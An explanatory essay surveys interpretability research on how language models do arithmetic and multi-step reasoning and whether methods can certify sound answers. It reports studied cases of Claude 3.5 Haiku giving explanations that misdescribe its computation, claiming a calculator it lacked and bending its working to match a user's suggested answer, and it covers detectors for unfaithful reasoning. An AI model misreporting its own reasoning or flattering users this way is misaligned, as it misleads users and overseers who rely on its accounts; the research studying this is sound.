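On a clock face, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. This is addition modulo 12, in which the numbers start again from zero at 12. Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, and worked out its method in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). The network turns each number into an angle, as a clock does, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. It then adds the angles with an identity from school trigonometry:

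$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Here a and b are the two numbers, and w is 2π/113 or a whole multiple of it. The network scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. If w were only 2π/113, the answers on either side of the correct one would score 0.998, too close to 1 to distinguish reliably. The network therefore adds up the scores from several values of w.

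This procedure is general in that it also works for pairs of numbers the network never saw in training. But it works only for addition modulo 113, and it doesn't add digit by digit, so it can't handle longer numbers.

Large language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, and their methods seem less systematic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues traced how Llama 3 8B and several other models answer short arithmetic questions. They found many neurons that each respond to a simple property of the numbers, such as whether the result falls within a certain range. Each neuron makes the answers that fit its property somewhat more probable. No single neuron determines the answer, but together they usually make the correct answer the most probable. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

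In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark report finding something closer to the clock method in three models of similar size. These models represent a number partly by its size and partly by its position on several circles. For example, its position on a circle that repeats every ten numbers gives its last digit. Size and circular position together form a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. The models appear to combine the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum, though Kantamneni and Tegmark did not establish exactly how.

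These accounts may describe the same computation at different levels. A neuron that detects a number's position on the ten-step circle would respond to its last digit, so anyone who studied that neuron alone would see a heuristic.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to see how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimates the size of the sum, combining "near 36" and "near 60" into "near 92". Another group computes the last digit, combining a number ending in 6 with one ending in 9 to give a sum ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95.

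This is very close to the rules of thumb in the first section, and nothing in the published account corresponds to carrying a 1. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, but learned to add through whatever adjustments made its answers more accurate. It gave this explanation after its answer, so the experiment doesn't show how it would add if it wrote the steps first.

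Haiku's rules are in one respect more general than the phrase "rules of thumb" suggests. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in astronomical tables, where the model had to predict the end of a measurement, and in academic citations. For the journal *Polymer*, the year of publication is always 1959 plus the volume number, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding a 9 and a 9, the model predicted 1998. Matching surface wording alone would not explain why the model uses the same component for a citation and a sum.

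The model can also use a sum as a step in a longer calculation. Given (4 + 5) × 3 in programming notation, it answers 27. The features for 4 + 5 push it towards writing "9", but other features detect that the expression continues, and the 9 then feeds into the multiplication.

The rules are much less general across number sizes. The researchers studied sums of two numbers below 100. A longer sum, such as 4,726 + 3,815, would require further rules, a different method or written steps.

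### Answers that need two facts

To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model could identify the state as Texas and then retrieve its capital, Austin. It could also skip Texas and associate Dallas directly with Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found both routes in Haiku's attribution graph. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin", and there was also a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

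To test the two-step route, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento" even though the prompt still contained "Dallas", so the direct connection was evidently too weak to determine the answer by itself. The result also shows that the later part of the computation finds the capital of whichever state it receives, as a step in a procedure should. The swap also worked with places other than US states, although the researchers sometimes had to activate those features more strongly.

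Other studies suggest that models don't always take the intermediate step. Pan and colleagues' survey of multi-step reasoning describes experiments by Biran and colleagues in which early layers identified the linking fact and later layers used it. Many errors occurred because the model identified the link too late, when few layers remained. The researchers corrected some of these errors by copying activations from a later layer back into an earlier one, giving the network another chance to use them.

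In a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues, models formed an internal representation of the linking fact when they answered without a shortcut, but often formed none when the question allowed a direct association. Performance fell by nearly a factor of three without such shortcuts. Lin and colleagues found a different shortcut in arithmetic, where models treated operations as if the order of the numbers didn't matter. This worked while the questions followed a fixed template, but accuracy collapsed when the premises came in random order.

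Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied longer chains in a three-layer model that they could examine closely. The model had six extra positions in which to compute before it answered, instead of writing out its steps. Its task was to multiply a number by the next one in a list, add 1, keep the remainder after division by 50, and repeat. Given 7, 4 and 3, it should get 7 × 4 + 1 = 29, then 29 × 3 + 1 = 88, which leaves a remainder of 38.

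On such two-step problems the model did compute the 29. Liang and Pan could read the intermediate result from the activations at all six positions. But when they gave the model a wrong second number and patched in activations from a correct run, only patches at the start of the computation restored the correct answer. At the later positions the result was still readable but no longer affected the answer. The last number in the list influenced the answer through a separate, direct route.

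With four or more steps, the model usually represented only the last one or two intermediate results. It may have left out earlier results because they can stop affecting the answer. For example, 7, 12 and 17 multiplied by 10 all leave a remainder of 20 when divided by 50, so it doesn't matter which of them came before. When the researchers replaced 50 with a prime number, only multiplication by zero erased such differences, and the model had to keep track of every step. Its accuracy then dropped, and the signs of intermediate results became faint or disappeared. A model can therefore skip steps because they are unnecessary, which can hide its inability to do them.

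Models that write their steps can store intermediate results in the text. In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) gave Ministral 3 8B nested true-or-false expressions with 31 operations. It answered 99.2% correctly with written steps and 59% without them, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers measured how clearly the model's activations separated cases where a given operation came out true from cases where it came out false. The separation was sharpest just before the model wrote the result, then faded, and rose again when the model needed that result for the next operation.

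Chun and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model is actively reasoning while it writes. The first peak is weak evidence, because any model about to write "True" has to represent that word. The second peak is more informative, since it comes when the earlier result becomes relevant again. But the researchers only measured the activations here, so the peaks don't prove that the model used the information.

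### Real, invented and backward working

Lindsey and colleagues also compared three examples of Haiku's written reasoning. In the first, the model had to find the square root of 0.64. The attribution graph showed it calculating the square root of 64, which matched what it wrote.

The second problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model could not calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had no access to one. The researchers found no sign of a calculation in the graph, only a guess. They caution that their method could have missed a calculation, and that the model might have used general knowledge of which cosines are likely.

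In the third case, the user said they had worked out the same problem by hand and got 4. The next step would be to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model divided 4 by 5 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, the model became less likely to write 0.8. They also varied the answer that the user suggested. In the cosine problem, the model's working always ended at the suggested answer. In the square-root problem, the model always found that the root of 64 was 8, though it sometimes hesitated.

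The experiments distinguished these cases, which a reader couldn't reliably tell apart from the text. They don't show how common each case is, because the researchers constructed the examples and knew what they were looking for. The graph also didn't show why the model attended to the user's suggestion, because that step happened in the attention part of the network.

Working backwards from a goal can also be useful. Haiku was trained to predict one token at a time, but it had learned to sometimes choose a rhyming word several tokens ahead and write towards it. After the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they activated a word they had chosen themselves in a random sample of 25 poems, the line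 ended in that word 70% of the time. They found such plans in only about half of the poems they investigated, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their features missed some plans.

### Symbols inside the activations

Rules such as "find the capital of this state" seem to need symbols that can move between positions. It isn't obvious how a list of activations could distinguish 4 − 7 from 7 − 4. If the network just added a list for 4 to a list for 7, both expressions would produce the same list.

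McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested a solution that one of them, Paul Smolensky, had proposed in 1990. (R. Thomas McCoy also led the work on ciphers and next-token prediction.) They describe each element of a structure as a filler and its position as a role, and represent the whole structure as

$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

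Each f is a list of numbers for a filler, and each r is a list for its role. The operation ⊗ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other, which ties a filler to its role. W and b then stretch, rotate and shift the sum. In a simple version, a filler is a single digit, and the roles "tens" and "ones" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Then 47 becomes (4, 0) + (0, 7) = (4, 7), while 74 becomes (7, 4).

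The researchers chose the fillers and roles for each task and fitted the equation to a network's activations, a method they call DISCOVER. To check the fit, they replaced the activations with the equation's output and let the network continue. They first tried this on small networks that had learned to copy, reverse or interleave lists of letters. The equation preserved at least 97% of the correct answers on average when each letter's role was its distance from both ends of the list. It did badly when all letters had the same role, so the networks represented order.

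They then tested GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short programs, and three kinds of grammatical change. At every layer, they replaced the model's activations for the words, numbers or code that varied between questions. The best replacements assumed that each token's activations represent that token and all earlier ones, with roles specific to the task, such as "adjective describing the object". With these replacements, the model did nearly as well as with its own activations. The largest gap in accuracy was 2.36%, on arithmetic.

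The equation also allows precise edits. Subtracting the term for one filler in a role and adding the term for another should change only that part of the structure. For −2 + 3 × −4, replacing the 3 with an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and such edits worked 97.8% of the time. Moving an adjective from the object of a sentence to its subject worked 98% of the time. Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%.

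McCoy and colleagues tested whether the method had simply memorised a separate pattern for every word in every position. They left some combinations of word and position out when fitting the equation, then checked whether it could predict them. If three words in a sentence are in unfamiliar positions and the method can only guess their order, it will be right one time in six. When several combinations were new, the method did substantially better than such guessing on five of the six tasks, the exception being arithmetic.

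These results are good evidence that GPT-OSS represents what is where and that its answers depend on this, but they show much less about how it gets from the question to the answer. The equation adds up a separate contribution from each number, so it contains no term for the product of 3 and −4. The multiplication must take place in the parts of the network that the researchers left alone. The researchers say they haven't explained how the network builds these representations, and they leave the question of how later parts process them for future work.

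A model can therefore represent a problem's structure and still reason invalidly about it. It must track which digit belongs to which number whether it carries or uses the rules of thumb. GPT-OSS got 24% of the syllogisms wrong, although the equation closely reproduced its performance on them. It could correctly represent that all gamblers are painters and that no polite agents are painters, and still draw the wrong conclusion about gamblers and polite agents.

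The symbols inside the network are also approximate. In one test, a separate decoder reconstructed complicated sentences from GPT-OSS's activations at the full stop. It was correct 71% of the time with the real activations and 96% with the equation's cleaner version, even though it was trained on the real ones. McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks are nearly, but not fully, symbol systems. They think some deviations may be useful, for instance for the parts of language that don't follow strict rules.

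### Representations a model can put into words

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a method for finding intermediate thoughts without specifying the roles in advance. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calls this method the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures an activation's average effect, across many contexts, on what the model eventually writes. This picks out the concepts that the model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. The researchers call these representations the J-space.

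The paper is named after a theory in neuroscience that the brain makes a small part of its activity widely available for speech and deliberate thought, while the rest runs automatically. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), an outside commentary, locates the J-space in a band of intermediate layers. The commentary influenced the paper while it was in progress. Whether any of this bears on consciousness is a separate question from whether the model reasons.

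The finding most relevant to reasoning is that the J-space carries the intermediate steps when the model works something out silently. According to Anthropic, once "France" is active there, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. This resembles the Texas case, except that many computations can use the same representation. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still wrote fluently, used correct grammar and recalled simple facts, but lost what Anthropic calls its "higher-order cognitive functions".

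If this result holds up, writing fluent text and doing multi-step work silently depend partly on different processes in the same model, and fluency is poor evidence of reasoning. Damage anywhere in a network tends to make difficult tasks fail first, which could explain part of the result. That explanation is less likely because J-space patterns are smaller in magnitude than other representations, so blocking them should do relatively little general damage.

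The J-space is a limited record of reasoning. It contains concepts the model could mention, but a model can have "France" in its J-space and still recall the wrong capital. The lens could also miss steps that the model has no words for.

### When rewording changes the answer

If a model had a sound procedure for a school mathematics question, "$5" and "5 dollars" should lead to the same internal problem. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, examined what happens inside three small models when they don't. They paired 677 questions with versions that changed either the names or the way of writing numbers, and counted a flip whenever a model got the original right and the new version wrong. For 60 flips per model, they ran the new version again, but replaced the activations at one layer with those from the original wherever the two texts differed. They also tried adding a fixed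 correction to the activations, based on the average difference between original and reworded questions:

| Model | Questions that flipped | Flips reversed by patching | Flips reversed by a fixed correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 33.5% | 43 of 60 | 12.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 45.1% | 3 of 60 | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.8% | 0 of 60 | 7.2% |

The flip rates exclude questions that went from wrong to right, so they overstate the net loss of accuracy. In all three models, changing how numbers were written caused more flips than changing names.

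The similar failures had different internal causes. In Llama, the effect of the wording usually passed through a layer where a single patch could undo it, while in Mistral and Qwen it was spread more widely. But a patch may contain part of the solution, because it comes from a run that reached the right answer. The fixed correction contains no solution to the particular question, and even in Llama it reversed only about one flip in eight.

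Han and colleagues also switched off one component at a time. In Qwen, this produced the right answer for up to 29 of the 60 flips, depending on the type of component. This may mean the model was already close to the right answer and something interfered. But they had 28 attempts per question for each type of component, one for every layer, so some of the successes could be luck.

When the answer flipped, the model's predictions for the two versions of a question also diverged earlier in the network. In Mistral, they diverged at layer 9.1 on average, compared with layer 11.6 for the other questions. So the failure often starts well before the final calculation, perhaps while the model is still processing the question. The study doesn't identify which method the model used in either case. A good procedure given a garbled problem could produce the same pattern as a shortcut that depended on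 the dollar sign.

### How often do both occur in one answer?

Lindsey and colleagues found several paths operating in parallel in almost every prompt they studied. When Haiku names the sport Michael Jordan plays, for instance, one path depends on features for Jordan, and another responds to the word "sport" by making the names of sports more likely.

Nobody has measured the share of ordinary answers that depend on a procedure, a shortcut or both, so these findings don't show that almost every answer combines the two. In the addition example, the two paths do different parts of the same calculation, and neither would produce 95 alone. The researchers also got satisfying insight from attribution graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published cases in which the method had worked, and they describe this selection as biased.

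The way models learn gives a reason to expect a mix of algorithms and shortcuts. Pan and colleagues describe experiments in which small transformers first memorised answers to two-step questions and only much later learned to combine the facts. The general circuit gradually replaced the memorising one. This change came sooner when the training data contained more conclusions drawn from each basic fact, and ordinary text often contains too few. Large models go through the change at different times for different subjects. A model could therefore have a general method for one kind of question and still rely on memorised associations for another.

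When both routes exist, a correct answer doesn't show which one mattered, because the route through Texas and the direct association both lead from Dallas to Austin. They give different answers only if the state is changed but the city isn't, as when the researchers substituted California for Texas. To find out how often the route through an intermediate step determines the answer, they would have to repeat this kind of substitution on a large, representative sample of questions, including those for which their current methods can't find the intermediate step.

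## Can interpretability certify that an answer came from a sound process?

When researchers replaced Claude 3.5 Haiku's features for Texas with those for California, it answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This is good evidence of how the model completed one sentence. A hospital that wants to rely on a model's advice needs stronger evidence, which would certify that an unchecked answer came from a process that works in cases of that kind.

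A certificate would have to cover the whole computation, because an unexamined part could contain the shortcut that determined the answer. It would have to rule out other explanations that fit the same experiments but predict different answers in new cases. It would also have to be valid for the user's own question, which researchers will rarely have tested, and be practical to repeat for every answer. The proof checker Lean comes close to this for formal proofs, because it checks every step, regardless of what produced it. No interpretability method yet does the same for a language model's reasoning.

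### More than one explanation can fit

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether a network's behaviour has only one valid explanation. They trained very small networks on logic functions such as "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is true but not both, or it could check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first" separately and accept either.

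The networks were small enough for a computer to search them almost exhaustively. In one, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, the researchers found 85 circuits that each computed the function perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, 536 different combinations of logic gates matched the activations in each circuit, which makes more than 45,000 explanations in all.

Starting from an algorithm instead of a circuit didn't solve the problem. Two proposed algorithms both got perfect scores when tested with interchange interventions, and a computer search found 159 ways of locating them in the network.

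When the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation, and preferring the simplest didn't single one out.

Language models might have fewer competing explanations because they learn many tasks. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions, and a language model learns far more than four. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects large models not to have many competing explanations should show why.

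They also consider a pragmatic reply, that an explanation needn't be unique if it helps people predict or control the network. But a certificate depends on whether the competing explanations agree about the next case. Exclusive-or has only four possible inputs, apart from the random noise added in training, so every explanation that fits all four gives the same answers. Rules of thumb and carrying agree only on small sums, so experiments on small sums that ruled out neither explanation couldn't certify the answer to a longer sum. A certificate could still be valid with several explanations if all of them led to the right answer, but nobody can list every explanation that fits a large model.

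### Mappings that do the work themselves

An interchange test also depends on how researchers translate between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. They usually allow only linear translations, such as rotating the axes. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without this limit, any algorithm can be made to fit any network, under assumptions they consider fairly weak. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations and that some activations can produce each possible output.

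An interchange test can wrongly support the hypothesis that a network adds three numbers by first computing S = a + b. Each set of numbers produces a distinct pattern of activations, so a flexible enough mapping can identify the numbers and compute S itself. If the interchange should change the answer to 12, the mapping can choose any activations that make the network output 12. The network then passes the test even though only the mapping computed S. A probe misleads researchers in the same way if it predicts a carry by adding 7 and 8 itself.

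Sutter and colleagues showed this with a standard task, completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. With flexible mappings, an algorithm for the task scored 100% in language models whose parameters were still random. These models had learned nothing, so they couldn't have been running the algorithm.

Linear mappings avoid the problem, but a linear test would miss any information that the network stores in another form, and there is growing evidence that networks do this. Researchers therefore have to decide how complicated a mapping to allow, and they have no principled way to choose. One safeguard would be to repeat the search on an untrained network. Sutter and colleagues found that the mapping needed for a perfect score became simpler as training progressed, so this comparison can show that training brought a network closer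 to an algorithm, but not that the network follows the algorithm on every input.

### Experiments that alter what they measure

Even with linear mappings, activation patching can make a network use a path that it normally doesn't. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues gave this warning in 2023. Consider a network that should output whatever number it receives. It has three units, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third:

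| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Input 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Input 3, with the average of units 1 and 2 taken from the other run | 5 | 2 | 3 | 7 |

Unit 1 holds the number but doesn't affect the output. Unit 2 could affect the output but is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 in ordinary runs. Patching either one alone has no effect. In the last row, researchers patch a direction that combines the two, setting their average to 3.5 and leaving their difference unchanged. The output becomes 7, as if they had found where the network stores the number, but in an ordinary run the output depends only on unit 3.

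According to Méloux and colleagues, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in part that explanations found this way still let people predict and manipulate a network's behaviour. That is a good reply if the aim is to control the network. But a certificate has to describe how the network reached its answer when nobody was patching it, and here the description obtained by patching is wrong.

An intervention can also miss a path that the network uses. Disabling one component may have little effect because a backup takes over, and something similar can happen with written reasoning. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-OSS-20B adds three-digit numbers in *Schrödinger's CoT*. For 204 + 443, the model's chain of thought contains "204 + 400 = 604, 604 + 40 = 644". The researchers changed one number in such a chain, for example replacing the second 604 with 704, and checked whether the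 model continued with 744 or still wrote 644.

Across 256 problems and five kinds of step, the model followed the change 39.3% of the time on average, but only 21.1% of the time for the second addition in the chain. This low rate could mean that the model rarely uses the number it has just written, but Kang and colleagues suspected that the model had detected the inconsistency and stopped relying on that number.

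To test this, they repeated the experiment but fixed the model's attention patterns at values from ordinary, unaltered runs. This made the model draw on the changed number about as much as it would normally draw on the correct one, and it followed the change 73.3% of the time. When they used attention patterns from other altered runs, it followed the change 14.7% of the time, so fixing the patterns doesn't explain the increase by itself. Their account also fits the finding that changes in the middle layers usually affected the answer, while changes in the first few layers usually didn't, perhaps because the model could still adjust in later layers.

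The 73.3% isn't the true rate either, since a run with borrowed attention patterns is also artificial. The main result concerns one step in simple addition, and most other steps showed a weaker effect. But the result is a reason to reconsider the experiments in which Jia and Mu planted errors in a chain of thought, because a model that ignores a planted error may still depend on that step when it is correct.

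When Kang and colleagues let the model keep writing, it openly corrected the error in 44 of the 60 continuations they labelled by hand. A process that corrects mistakes is arguably sounder than one that repeats them. In eight other continuations, the model calculated with the wrong number but still gave the right answer, so it must have reached that answer another way. The researchers note that even an open correction could be a rationalisation, if the model already had the answer and wrote the correction to get back to it.

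### Coverage and cost

Attribution graphs start from a record of an ordinary run, so they are less prone to this problem, but they leave attention and the error terms unexplained. Anthropic estimated that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts. That figure measures only how often the researchers learned something useful. The graphs would have explained the whole computation for far fewer prompts, if any.

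The methods also take a lot of computation. Dura and colleagues patched activations from a chain of thought into a run without one, using a model with only half a billion parameters. Each token position took about 30 seconds on a single graphics card, so a chain of 1,000 tokens would take more than eight hours. They tested every attention head at every position separately, and a more selective method would be faster, but the models people rely on are far larger and often write much longer chains.

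People must then interpret the results. When Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, it said that understanding the circuits took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of a few dozen words. Researchers would have to automate this work to check every answer, and two groups have tried.

### Recognising wrong steps

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, 2025) trained a classifier to predict whether each written step was correct, based on the computation behind it. They replaced part of every layer in Llama 3.1 8B with transcoders and made an attribution graph for each step. The classifier's input was a set of numbers summarising each graph, such as how many features were active and how densely they were connected.

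The table shows the classifier's scores on true-or-false expressions, on arithmetic and on the school mathematics questions of GSM8K. A score is the chance, in per cent, that the program rates a random wrong step as more suspicious than a random correct one. Guessing would score 50. The first row gives the best score among ten methods that didn't use graphs, such as measuring the model's confidence or training a probe on its activations:

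| Method | True-or-false expressions | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method without graphs | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |
| Graphs, trained on the same task | 75.9 | 92.5 | 70.2 |
| Graphs, trained on true-or-false expressions | – | 69.6 | 44.4 |
| Graphs, trained on arithmetic | 61.6 | – | 57.0 |
| Graphs, trained on GSM8K | 45.8 | 55.1 | – |
| Graphs, trained on all three tasks | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |

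The classifier beat every other method on a task it had been trained on, so the graphs contain information about errors. But it transferred poorly to new tasks, doing worse than the best method without graphs in five of six cases and worse than guessing in two. Training on all three tasks mostly restored its performance, but this approach requires labelled examples of each kind of problem a user might ask about.

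False alarms would be a serious problem even on familiar tasks. When set to catch 95% of the wrong steps, the classifier also flagged 37% of the correct ones in arithmetic and 80% in GSM8K. If false alarms were independent, a correct five-step solution would pass with none about 10% of the time in arithmetic and less than once in 2,000 in GSM8K.

When Zhao and colleagues plotted the graphs, most wrong steps lay among the correct ones, but some correct steps fell in a region with no wrong ones. A certificate could in principle approve only the steps inside such a region. This would need a lot of evidence because errors are rare. Even 1,000 steps without a mistake would be compatible with an error rate of 0.3%.

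The researchers also used the graphs to repair mistakes. When asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly calculated 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied by 7 too early. In the graph, the researchers found an active feature associated with multiplication. When they switched it off, the model added 7 first and reached the correct answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature. These repairs are better evidence of a cause than the classifier's scores. But there are only two of them, and Jia and Mu's attempts at steering mostly failed. Zhao and colleagues call the repairs a proof of concept and say that their method takes too much computation to be a practical verifier.

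### Recognising unfaithful chains

A correct step in a model's written reasoning can still misdescribe how the model reached its answer. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents CIE-Scorer, a program meant to detect this by comparing the written reasoning with the computation behind it. CIE-Scorer picks a few informative tokens from each sentence, preferring those where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed what followed. It makes an attribution graph for those tokens alone, compresses the graph into a list of numbers, and makes a second list from the model's activations for the whole sentence. The score for a chain is the distance between the two sequences of lists, taking into account how the sentences relate to one another.

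They tested the program on chains of thought from Llama 3.1 8B that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. The table shows how often each method agreed with the label, in per cent:

| Questions | CIE-Scorer | Zhao and colleagues' method | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 69.0 | out of memory | 52.9 |
| Common misconceptions | 78.0 | 68.0 | 61.1 |
| Algebra | 77.0 | 63.0 | 73.7 |
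| Biology | 78.0 | out of memory | 70.2 |

CIE-Scorer did best on all four sets, though on algebra its lead over a judge that only read the text was small. It traced 62% to 69% fewer tokens than the older method and used about half as much memory. After training on biology, it did about as well on logic as it did after training on logic. Transfer to or from algebra was much weaker, and usually cut its F1 score by more than half.

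The distance sounds like a direct measurement of unfaithfulness, but the program learns it from the labels. For each chain, training reduces

$$L = (1 - y)\,s + y\,\max(0,\; m - s)$$

where s is the distance and y is 1 if people labelled the chain unfaithful and 0 if they labelled it faithful. Training therefore shrinks the distance for chains labelled faithful and increases it, up to a margin m, for the others. A large distance means that a chain resembles those that people called unfaithful.

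People assign the labels based on signs they can observe, such as steps that seem to justify an answer chosen in advance or that don't connect with the conclusion. They might well label Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carried a 1 as faithful, because nothing in the text shows that the model added in another way. A detector trained on such labels is unlikely to catch the most convincing false explanations, which users most need help detecting.

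### Why a detector isn't a certificate

The labels also limit Zhao and colleagues' classifier, because they record only whether each step is correct. Even a perfect classifier would label a sum as correct if the model had got it right by rules of thumb.

A calculator can check arithmetic with less computation and far fewer errors than a detector. A detector would be most valuable for questions that have no such checker, like whether to take a job. But nobody can label the steps in that kind of advice as reliably as the steps in a sum, so developers would have to train the detector on other tasks and hope that it transferred. Both studies give reasons to doubt that it would transfer reliably.

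Detectors can still be useful. A hospital could use one to flag suspicious answers for a doctor to review, provided someone had measured how many errors it missed on similar cases. Doctors use imperfect screening tests in the same way. The measured error rate applies to cases like those in the study, and it could change if developers retrained the model or rewarded it during training for avoiding alarms.

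### How much should researchers try to understand?

Interpretability researchers disagree about whether to aim for more than this. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, said it had turned away from reverse-engineering whole networks. It now starts from a concrete problem, chooses a task on which it can measure progress, and tries simple methods first. One reason for the change was that, in the team's tests, sparse autoencoders did worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Under this approach, a partial explanation is good enough if it improves performance on the task.

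Nick Cammarata argued the opposite in October 2026, that networks are far more readable than researchers believe. He had earlier led *Curve Circuits* (2021), a study of how an image-recognition network detects curves. He and his co-authors understood the mechanism well enough to build a replacement for it by setting the connections by hand. This is a demanding test because a replacement should fail if the explanation behind it left out something important. If researchers could do the same for a model's reasoning, they would solve much of the coverage problem.

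Detecting curves is a much narrower task than giving medical advice, so success there is weak evidence about language models. A working replacement also shows only that one explanation is sufficient. Another explanation might work equally well on the tested cases but differ on a new one, as in Méloux and colleagues' small networks. Greater readability would make such differences easier to find, but researchers would still have to look for them.

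The benefits of DeepMind's approach can be measured, which helps someone deciding whether to use a model now. But results on one task may be a poor guide to results on another. Zhao and colleagues' classifier scored 92.5 on arithmetic but 57.0 on school mathematics questions, which also consist largely of arithmetic. The researchers discovered this by testing it on labelled questions. Without labels, they would have needed to understand the network well enough to predict where the classifier would fail.
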